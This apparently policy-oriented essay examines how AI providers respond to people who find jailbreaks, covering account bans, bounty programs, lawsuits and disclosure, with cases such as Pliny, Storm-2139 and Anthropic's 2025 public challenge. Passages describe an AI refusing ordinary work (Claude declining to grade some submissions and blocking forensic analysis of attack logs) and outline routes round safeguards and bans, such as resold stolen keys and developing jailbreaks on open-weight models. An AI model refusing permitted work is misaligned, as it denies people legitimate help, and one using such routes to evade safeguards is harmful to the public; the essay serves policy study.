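# Banning, Rewarding or Suing People Who Find AI Jailbreaks

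## What can a provider do once it knows who found a jailbreak?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. People outside the AI companies regularly find jailbreaks, and sometimes the provider (the company that runs the model and controls the accounts) learns who found one, or at least which account they used. It can then close the account, pay for the finding, sue the person or do nothing. People who find jailbreaks talk to each other, so how the provider treats one of them may affect whether others report a jailbreak, publish it, sell it or keep quiet.

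### Jailbreaks and the safeguards they get past

Most jailbreaks are extra text wrapped around a request the model would otherwise refuse. Ben Hayum, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same text works on many different requests, even in unrelated fields (*Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, 2026). A nonuniversal one works on only one or a few requests.

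People who test for universal jailbreaks need a more precise criterion. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defenses for Anthropic's Claude models, testers had to find one strategy that got detailed answers to all eight harmful queries in a set. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects someone building a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer would not help them much. At the other end of the scale, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes minor jailbreaks, which work only on requests that the company blocks out of caution and thinks are probably harmless.

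Providers use several layers of defense against jailbreaks. Access controls limit who can use a model, and training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check the exchange as it happens and block what looks dangerous. Providers also check for patterns of misuse afterwards, which can lead them to an account.

Safeguards don't stop every jailbreak, so providers will keep having to deal with people who find them. By January 2026 Anthropic had a defense that survived more than 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, according to CNAS. But three months later the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

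### How a discoverer becomes known

The discoverer is whoever first finds a working jailbreak, whatever they do with it next. Some discoverers publish their jailbreaks. VentureBeat reported that in May 2024 a person calling themselves Pliny the Prompter posted a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after the model's debut. Others write to the provider. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety program MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025. When nobody comes forward, the provider has only its logs, which it can use to trace the jailbreak to an account.

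Logs are by far the weakest evidence of who found a jailbreak. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid service, to produce illicit content on its Azure OpenAI service. Thieves had scraped the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim who said he had paid a reseller $4 for the Claude key his hacking tool used.

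A reseller can also hide all its customers from the provider. Todd reports in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that Kriminal, a chatbot its operators market to cybercriminals for up to $99 a month, runs on jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. xAI would presumably see the reseller's account but none of its subscribers.

The first account a provider catches using a jailbreak may belong to the person who discovered the jailbreak, someone who copied it from a forum, or someone who bought it. The account may even belong to a customer who has never heard of the method.

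### Finding, publishing, selling and using

Someone who has found a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it, use it or stay silent. These choices differ a good deal in the harm they do, though people often treat them as the same.

Finding a jailbreak harms nobody by itself, but it usually breaks the provider's rules. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that probing a model for harmful output violates providers' usage policies. (Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their makers.) A provider therefore has grounds to close a careful researcher's account as well as a criminal's.

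Publishing a jailbreak gives strangers the method, though a paper that names the general approach and gives a success rate is less useful to an attacker than a prompt ready to paste. Selling one probably reaches fewer people, but they are willing to pay for a way past the safeguards. Using a jailbreak to get harmful help is what the safeguards exist to prevent, and people can do it with a jailbreak someone else found.

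One person can move between these acts quickly. Mascellino writes that Trim posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026, and was marketing a product built on it by June 21. A provider that looked at him in April would have seen someone publishing a method, as Pliny does.

Other jailbreaks involve several people with different roles. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups in a network the company calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote tools for getting around the safeguards of AI services, others modified and supplied the tools, and a third group used them, often to make sexual images of celebrities.

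Someone who reports a jailbreak can also publish it. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual arrangement in software security, the finder reports a flaw privately, waits through an embargo, traditionally of a few months, while the company repairs it, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a coordination center in the United States, has brokered such arrangements since 1988 and has also handled jailbreaks. In a 2025 advisory for the center, Cullen credited two people by name for reporting jailbreaks that affected several companies' services, and noted that various vendors had changed those services in response.

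Most people who find jailbreaks have no such route. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak, and much of what those two offered came with a non-disclosure agreement. Shayne Longpre, lead author of an earlier proposal for reporting AI flaws, called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West" in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

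### The provider's options

On the other side of the table the provider has roughly seven responses, and it can combine them.

- Do nothing. When the researchers Fire and Rokach told leading AI companies about a universal jailbreak, some never answered and others replied that it fell outside their bounty programs, according to Futurism. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing more.
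- Send a warning. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that they had received a fair number of these, and at that time no bans.
- Ban the account, by suspending it or closing it for good. The ban can cover one user or a whole organization.
- Pay, usually through a jailbreak bounty, which is a standing offer of money for a jailbreak that meets set criteria. For the bounty program in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 participants from 800 applications.
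- Hire the person, or give them vetted access. FAR.AI staff find attacks on new models and work with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them, as one of them explains in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Pliny was doing paid red teaming, the deliberate testing of a system by attacking it, by 2024.
- Sue. Microsoft filed a case against ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four defendants the following February.
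- Refer the case to the police. Microsoft said at the same time that it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

This list omits repairing the safeguard because a provider can do that whichever response it picks. But a provider can confuse responding to the person with fixing the problem. For example, a company that has banned someone may feel less urgency about blocking the method that person found, because it has already visibly acted.

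### Four kinds of discoverer

Professional researchers look for jailbreaks as part of their job at a university, a testing organization or another company. They usually have a reputation to protect and want to publish eventually. Their standing gives them limited influence over AI companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that these companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are and don't promise to act on any particular one.

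Some people look for jailbreaks as a hobby. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) reports interviews with 28 people who attacked language models in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared, including professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm models could do, and most of the jailbreaks of that period went straight onto public social media. The researchers concluded that the activity was non-malicious, but their evidence mainly covers the visible community in early 2023. They recruited the people most active in open online discussion and asked them for further names, which would seldom turn up anyone selling jailbreaks or using them in secret.

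Hobbyists also differ in how they respond to authority. When asked about motives, Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something."

Some people get past a safeguard by accident while doing something else. They may be building test data for another project or wording a routine request differently. Willison (2026) quotes an account of such rewording, in which an ordinary request to fix code got past a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5. Accidental finders may not know they have found anything, and if the provider learns of it at all, it will probably be through the logs.

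Abusers use jailbreaks to get harmful help, or sell them. Trim and the members of Storm-2139 are in this group. Many abusers use methods that somebody else found.

The categories overlap, and people move between them. Pliny went from hobby to contract work in under a year, and the Anthropic bounty program described in *Constitutional Classifiers* drew professors and experienced contractors as well as newcomers. In a single session, a researcher checking whether a jailbreak really works and an abuser who wants the answer may send the model much the same text, so a provider needs other signals of intent.

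### Why punishment leaves the jailbreak open

Even if the provider bans the right person, the jailbreak still exists, and anyone who has seen it can copy it. Copies can circulate for months. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen and colleagues sorted jailbreak prompts from public sources into families and dated their appearances. One family circulated for 280 days, from February to November 2023, and another for 271. Those figures measure how long people kept posting the prompts, some of which may have stopped working well before people stopped sharing them. Pliny claimed in 2024 that none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, because a few retries or changed words would make them work again. Pliny has an interest in saying so, and defenses have improved a great deal since then.

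Even if nobody leaks a jailbreak, someone else can find it independently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If the techniques are that common, a second person may soon find the same jailbreak. The jailbreaks in the CERT/CC advisory also worked on more than one company's models, and a ban at one provider doesn't stop someone from using them at another.

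A provider closes a jailbreak by changing its safeguards. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's protections in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Banning the researchers instead would have avoided those extra flags, but the technique would still have worked.

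The discoverer's conduct still matters, because it affects how dangerous an open jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks has four components, one of which is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets the full score on that component, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. CNAS proposes a similar measure called diffusion. On either scale, the same prompt becomes more serious if its finder chooses to post it.

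This suggests two tests for any response. The first is whether it makes the next discoverer more likely to report privately, or more likely to publish, sell or say nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that people without a decent way to report will go public or turn to the black market, though one of them made a report that a company ignored. Microsoft saw members of Storm-2139 blaming one another after its lawsuit became public, and took this as a sign of deterrence. Both claims may be right, because they concern different people.

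The other test of a response is whom it affects. If someone jailbreaks a model using a stolen key, closing the account cuts off the customer who owned the key, while the thief switches to another one. A strict rule against jailbreaking most affects people who report jailbreaks under their own names, because those are the people a provider can find.

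## What does banning the discoverer achieve?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking in their rules for users, so they can close a discoverer's account without showing that the jailbreak hurt anyone. A ban is also cheap, because the provider doesn't have to hire a lawyer or pay a bounty.

### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, bans using the company's services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards." Both are on the same list as terrorism and weapons development. A researcher who tests a model without an invitation therefore breaks the rules even if every attempt fails. OpenAI can grant exceptions to individual partners, case by case, and may require written terms.

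Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is a little narrower. It applies to people who "intentionally bypass or interfere with" the guardrails, for example by jailbreaking, and it exempts anyone Anthropic has authorized in advance. The word "intentionally" should protect someone who gets past a safeguard by accident, although Anthropic would have to infer their intentions from the logs. The company adds that being blocked is not in itself a violation.

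Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters," for example by manipulating the model. Google says it may make exceptions for scientific, educational or other reasons, but the policy contains no procedure for requesting one.

OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to get permission before looking for jailbreaks. Someone who finds one without permission has broken the rules, even if they report it the same day. Unless the company has promised not to ban good-faith researchers, they keep their account only if it chooses not to enforce the rule.

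### From a warning to a closed account

All three companies describe a series of steps that starts with a warning, though none of them promises to go through every step.

OpenAI can warn users who try to get around its safety filters and permanently deactivate their accounts after further violations, according to its *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?*. The process is more mechanical for developers who use its models through the API. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a classifier grades requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organization that repeatedly crosses the high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model.

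A developer can also attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest of the organization. OpenAI currently uses these individual blocks for suspicious biological or chemical activity, and it has no way to lift them.

Anthropic can slow down or limit an account before suspending or terminating it. Google may first email a user of its Gemini API to ask what they are doing, then limit or pause their access. Google's *Abuse monitoring* calls permanent closure a last resort for serious violations, but closure can extend to other Google services. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also says that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, which is a much heavier penalty than losing a chatbot for someone who keeps their email and documents there.

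People can appeal a ban at all three companies. OpenAI takes appeals through a link in its notice or through an online form, and asks how the person was using the service. Anthropic's form works only for someone logged in with the banned account, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says to expect slower replies than usual after a recent launch.

Some users say the early steps never happen. In *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complains that the company shuts down API customers without warning and keeps their prepaid credit. This is one person's complaint, but a better-known user made a similar one in October 2026.

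### The o1 warnings and Pliny's ban

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI kept the raw reasoning hidden, and some users tried to get the model to reveal it. Futurism reported that they then received emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and warning that they could lose access to the model if they committed further violations.

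Marco Figueroa of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got one of these emails after a series of jailbreaks. He complained that he was now "on the get banned list" although he was doing research, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models*.

The threat was fairly mild, since it concerned one model and left the rest of the account alone. But it treated Figueroa, who was testing whether the model would produce forbidden output, the same as users who wanted to know how it arrived at ordinary answers. Access to that reasoning doesn't necessarily help anyone do harm. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to hide it, because competitors could use it to train their own models. The ban on extracting "protected reasoning" appears in a passage of the company's current rules about training rival models, where OpenAI argues that such copying can transfer a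 model's abilities without its safeguards.

Pliny, the hobbyist turned contractor, had reported warnings but no bans in 2024. They lost their OpenAI account in spring 2025, but OpenAI quickly restored it and apologized.

The brief ban sent other jailbreakers a confusing signal, because they could reasonably conclude either that OpenAI had made a mistake or that it enforces the rule less strictly against someone with a large following.

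### Reddit and X

Social media companies can also act against jailbreakers, but they mainly control where people talk about jailbreaks. In December 2025 Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 users, without notice to its members, PiunikaWeb reported. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which covers interference with the normal use of the site. Some people speculated that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

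X was changing its terms at about the same time. Pliny noticed that the new version, in force since January 15, 2026, forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection (putting instructions to a model inside other text) when the aim is to override safety controls. Violators could lose their accounts. Users who read only X's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), would probably have missed this, because it mentions only added "prohibitions against interfering with the services."

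Two companies acted within weeks of each other, under different rules. That is weak evidence for PiunikaWeb's suggestion that the major platforms were coordinating.

The effects on the jailbreakers are a little clearer. Reddit users moved to Discord servers, and some moved their prompts to decentralized platforms. Anyone could read the Reddit forum, including safety staff at OpenAI and researchers working on studies like *Do Anything Now*, but many Discord servers require an invitation. Closing the forum probably made jailbreaks harder to find, both for casual newcomers and for the people trying to fix them.

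### A mistaken ban over a television

On October 23, 2026, a security researcher who posts on X as @log4j wrote that OpenAI had banned them for "cyber abuse." They had been using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reverse-engineer a 2025 Samsung television, which means studying the finished product to learn how its software works. People usually do this to change or repair a device they own. It need not involve a jailbreak, but a safety filter can misclassify it as an attack.

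Most of what is public about this ban comes from @log4j, who said they had worked only on their own devices and had never used OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. They said they lost about $500 in credit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) that @log4j had published their work on the television two days before the ban, and suggested that the attention had played a part. An automated filter could just as well have flagged the sessions without anyone at OpenAI seeing the post.

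On November 3, eleven days after announcing the ban, @log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologized and restored access. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

The story has some support from inside the company. Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, had already written publicly that the blocks on reverse engineering were "mostly accidental" and that Codex users were free to do it.

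Others described similar trouble. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) mentions a user who said on October 12 that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account. It also mentions a developer who complained on November 2, a week after Gogineni had promised a fix, that they got a "Cyber Abuse" warning after a security review of their own code. On November 10 the site wrote that OpenAI had not said how many accounts were affected or whether it would restore them.

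@log4j and Pliny both had an audience, which can embarrass a company into looking again. Most people who appeal don't have that advantage, so these two cases don't show that OpenAI usually corrects its errors quickly. Anthropic alone overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and very few of those can have made the news.

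### The case for banning people anyway

A ban makes most sense when someone is currently using the account to do harm. In August 2026 OpenAI closed a cluster of accounts that were promoting a sham think tank and an index that flattered Russia (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). The same month it banned the accounts of a scam operation in the Cambodian town of Poipet, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments. A ban also makes sense against someone who is using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon, because the provider can close the account immediately, while repairing the safeguard may take longer.

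A ban can be useful even if it only interrupts misuse temporarily. If someone who needs dozens of answers to build a weapon loses their account every time a classifier catches them, they have to find a new one and risk drawing attention again before they can continue. Banning repeated probing also makes it slower and harder to find a jailbreak by trial and error, because that involves many failed attempts, which monitoring is likely to catch.

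Bans also help convince people that the rule will be enforced. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards alongside threats and terrorism among the things its policies may prohibit, and the company says it works hard to enforce those policies. If it never closed an account for jailbreaking, people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. The o1 emails could deter only people who thought OpenAI might follow through.

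The strength of these arguments depends on how hard it is to get a new account. OpenAI concedes in its advice to developers that blocking an individual works only if the developer can stop that person from opening another account. In the Poipet case, OpenAI banned the existing accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

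### What a ban costs an abuser and a researcher

An abuser can replace a banned account cheaply. The criminal Trim said he had paid only $4 for his Claude key, and a reseller's customers need no account of their own. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that the Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in August had hidden behind VPNs, services that disguise where a user is connecting from. OpenAI now makes some users verify their identity, which should raise the price of a new account. The check does less to stop someone using a stolen key, because the key's real owner may already have passed it.

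Someone who tests models under their own name loses much more. @log4j's $500 would have bought more than a hundred keys at Trim's price, though the comparison relies on two people's word and involves two different companies. A ban also stops paid work that depends on the model and any research that needs the same account to reproduce a result. The person may lose access to saved conversations too. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* relayed unverified reports from people who could no longer reach their stored chats after a closure. Anthropic lets banned users log in to export their data, but may restrict what they can take, depending on the violation.

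An honest person also can't come back after a ban. Anthropic forbids getting around a ban by opening a new account or using an existing one, and it forbids others from giving a banned person access. A colleague who lets a banned member of a university lab use the lab's account is therefore breaking Anthropic's rules too. The researcher will probably comply to protect their reputation and job, while an abuser who has already bought a stolen key has no such reason to comply.

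A ban may well therefore keep people out for longest when the provider had least reason to fear them. A company could reduce this difference by checking everyone's identity more strictly, but that would slightly inconvenience ordinary customers and still miss people who buy access from a reseller.

Nobody seems to have published data on how many people return after being banned for jailbreaking. The closest figure is Anthropic's count of bans for all causes. The company reported closing 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Those totals include people who signed up from unsupported countries, and there is no separate figure for jailbreaking or for returning users.

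The increase is hard to interpret. Anthropic may have gained users or become better at catching violations. Many of the same people may also have opened a new account after each ban and been counted several times, in which case a high number of bans would partly be a sign that bans don't last. Only the providers could settle this, for example by matching payment details or distinctive prompts across accounts and publishing how long a banned jailbreaker typically stays away.

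For now, a ban looks most useful for interrupting an account that is currently producing harmful output, especially if the provider can also make it difficult to register again. It would interrupt very little if the person has already published a jailbreak under a name the provider knows.

### What the provider stops seeing

As long as a discoverer keeps their account, the provider can look at what they try. Google, for instance, keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days to check for violations. A known tester's failed attempts show which safeguards they expect to be weak. Their successes can show the provider what to repair, sometimes before the tester has told anyone else. After a ban, the provider stops getting this information, and if the tester returns under another name, the provider has to identify them again.

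Some of the work may move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no provider logs what they do. Koebler found people who use AI for reverse engineering moving from the big companies' models to alternatives where no company could disable their accounts. Matt Brown, a security researcher, for example, told 404 Media that he is buying hardware to run models himself. VPNLab.io reported his complaint that the big labs' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model." He had recently used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to find hidden commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

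Professional security teams have done the same. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's own models, its staff first tried Claude. Claude's guardrails flagged the attack logs as an attack and blocked much of the work. The staff switched to an earlier GLM model on their own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 steps of the break-in, according to 凤凰网. They also switched to keep the attack data in-house.

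These examples are only partly about bans. Brown and the Hugging Face staff left because of refusals and shifting rules, and any capable model could do the task they wanted help with. Someone who wants to test Claude's safeguards still has to use Claude. Running a large model at home also takes a powerful computer and some skill, which will put off many hobbyists and perhaps some abusers.

A banned tester could still do much of the preparation elsewhere. Some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, so the tester could develop one on an open-weight model and try it on ChatGPT or Claude only at the end, through someone else's account. The provider would then see a few successful requests from an unfamiliar account, without the weeks of failed attempts that might have warned it.

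## What do jailbreak bounties pay for, and on what terms?

A jailbreak bounty gives people a reason to test models where the provider can watch. Anthropic and OpenAI both run one, with top prizes of $35,000 and $50,000 respectively. They pay only for universal jailbreaks that get a model to answer questions about biological weapons. Only people the company has admitted beforehand can win, so someone who finds a jailbreak by chance and then reports it can rarely claim a prize. Participants must also sign an NDA, a contract not to reveal their findings without the company's consent.

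### From exclusion to $50,000

OpenAI's first bounty, in April 2023, offered $200 to $20,000 for flaws in its software, such as login or payment problems. More than 500 people signed up and found 14 flaws within a day, as Pringle reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (2023). But OpenAI did not pay people for getting its models to produce incorrect or malicious content, so jailbreaks earned nothing.

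Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in August 2024. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, testers would attack safeguards that the company had not yet released, which gave it a chance to repair them before the public could try. OpenAI began paying for jailbreaks in July 2025, with a contest on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. The main offers since 2024 look like this:

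| Opened | Target | Test | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers | Ten questions on weapons | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public demo | Eight questions on chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Questions on weapons | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
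| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten questions on biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | Five questions on biology | $25,000 |
| By mid-2026 | Anthropic's current program | A fixed set of questions on biology | $35,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later OpenAI models | OpenAI's fixed biology challenge | $50,000 |

The $35,000 figure comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that compares what the companies offer. Only the February 2025 demo was open to everyone, while the rest required an invitation or an application.

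### OpenAI's biology bounty, step by step

Researchers first submit a short application giving their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) also required a 150-word plan. Applicants must have an existing ChatGPT account. OpenAI also invites testers it already trusts.

People accepted into the program sign the NDA and get access to a separate bounty platform. The NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications," where completions are the model's answers. A winner therefore can't publish the method, and presumably can't describe how OpenAI handled the report either. OpenAI's public terms give no end date for this duty, whereas a researcher under an embargo knows roughly when they can publish.

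OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of the company's biosafety questions. The prompt had to work in a new chat with no earlier messages, and without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI had set the same moderation condition for the GPT-5 round in August 2025.

The moderation rule makes the test more realistic, because an abuser who repeatedly triggers moderation may lose the account before getting what they need. But a prompt that gets all five answers can still miss the main prize if it triggers moderation once, even though the model itself answered.

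In April 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak only, so anyone who came second was not guaranteed any payment. It could give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, so a tester who got four answers out of five couldn't know in advance how much they would receive, if anything. In the two 2025 rounds, OpenAI had also promised $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts, but the 2026 terms contain no such prize.

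The April round covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding agent. On July 9 OpenAI turned the contest into an ongoing private program, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. It kept the NDA and the discretionary awards. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on July 27, and the company said it would tell participants about later changes in scope. It didn't say whether anyone had won the old prize.

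### What the public programs leave out

In March 2026 OpenAI also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI misuse problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. The program excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI directed people who find them to its private campaigns. The public program does cover attacks in which hidden text hijacks someone's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Quinn, writing for the Scottish technology site DIGIT, put the top payment at $7,500.

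Two items on the list are surprising given the warnings and bans of the past few years. OpenAI will consider paying for model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, although some o1 users received threatening emails in 2024 for doing something similar. It will also consider paying for ways to evade an account ban.

OpenAI may also reward flaws that aren't on the list, which could include a serious jailbreak. It decides case by case, and the flaw must lead directly to harm and have a specific fix that the researcher can identify. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language or give information anyone could find with a search engine.

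The repair requirement is probably the main obstacle. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's rules, which exclude disallowed content because it is "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes." An engineer can often fix a faulty login by changing some code, but fixing a jailbreak may require retraining a classifier, and a reworded prompt may still get past it. Anthropic likewise says that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks. It adds that the industry has no agreed way to measure a jailbreak's severity, which must make it hard to set a fair price.

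In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for software flaws to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is more than three times what it offers for a universal jailbreak on biological weapons. The new terms also include a loyalty scheme and extra money for well-written reports. Pogorelec gives no indication that jailbreaks qualify.

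Other companies pay even less for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in July 2025 that Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty for abuse of its products, and that Meta paid only for privacy and security issues, such as getting a model to reveal its training data. It listed no jailbreak bounty for xAI. Google still excluded jailbreaks in 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post, although it offered up to $20,000 for attacks that make its AI products leak a user's data or take harmful actions.

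### Anthropic's public test in February 2025

The best evidence on what a bounty can achieve comes from the one contest open to anyone. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its new classifiers. Anthropic offered no money at first, but two days in it announced $10,000 for the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

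The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four of them did in the last two days.

Anthropic decided that one of the four, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the tester had fed the model parts of one answer and had to rework the prompt for some of the other questions. The remaining two had used several different jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others. Anthropic paid all four anyway, for a total of $55,000, which was $25,000 more than it had promised.

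It also named the winners and described in general terms the techniques that had worked. A company can evidently pay for jailbreaks without requiring the complete silence that OpenAI asks for, at least when the target is a demo.

Claude graded the submissions but refused to mark about 1% of them, including 10% of those for one question. Anthropic later calculated that regrading would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. Most people affected resubmitted, and Anthropic rechecked the work of two people who had passed seven questions but failed the eighth.

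Anthropic paid little for what it got out of the contest. Salia Asanova, one of the winning pair, told HackerOne that it showed "the high return on investment for collaborative efforts." The prize money averages about $15 for each hour participants spent, and about 335 of them received nothing.

### What an unclaimed prize shows

Most bounties with published results ended without a winner. In Anthropic's 2024 program, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get ten answers, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. None succeeded. SecurityWeek reported that another Anthropic bounty, held before Fable 5's launch in June 2026, ran for over 1,000 hours and also found no universal jailbreak.

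These results show only that some motivated people tried for a certain time, under certain rules, and failed.

Participants in the public demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If people found such jailbreaks at a steady rate, a 1,000-hour program would end without a winner about three times in four, and a 3,000-hour program a little under half the time. By this rough estimate, the bounty for Fable 5 would probably have ended without a winner even if its safeguards had been no better than the ones people broke in a week in 2025.

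One success is a poor basis for estimating a rate, and some hours of testing are far more productive than others. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. But the calculation shows how little 1,000 hours of testing can rule out, especially when a popular model gets that much use within minutes of its release.

Bounty results are more informative when the provider publishes near misses instead of reporting only that nobody won, because near misses give some idea of how close people came. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in 2024 nobody got more than six of the ten answers at the full level of detail, though testers did extract some harmful information. In 198,000 later attempts on its improved classifiers, Anthropic found one high-risk vulnerability.

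Whether a tester wins also depends on how a win is defined, as a near miss in 2024 shows. A tester's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic then found that its servers were letting through up to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the output as harmful. It attributed the result to this error rather than to the classifier, and continued to say that nobody had won. That is fair as a judgment of the classifier, but a person trying to build a weapon would have received the extra paragraph regardless of the cause.

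Test conditions can make jailbreaking easier or harder than it is in real misuse. Participants in the 2025 demo could use the grader to check immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas an abuser might have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and update its defenses. On the other hand, abusers have no deadline and can buy a method from someone more skilled.

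Nobody knows who chooses not to enter these bounty programs. A skilled tester may decide that a small chance of $25,000 isn't worth weeks of work, or may refuse to sign the NDA. Someone who already has a working jailbreak can keep it if using it is worth more to them than the prize. A prize may therefore go unclaimed partly because people who could have won it didn't enter.

### Selling a jailbreak to somebody else

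People can also legally sell jailbreaks to buyers other than the model's provider. The best-known buyer is probably 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program, which covers models from several companies. Hall (2026) explains in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN pays according to severity and impact, but gives no prices.

0DIN keeps the jailbreaks in a catalog and tries all of them on each new model. When Fable 5 came out, 11 worked on the first day. By the same count, 130 had worked on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to the model while 0DIN was still testing.

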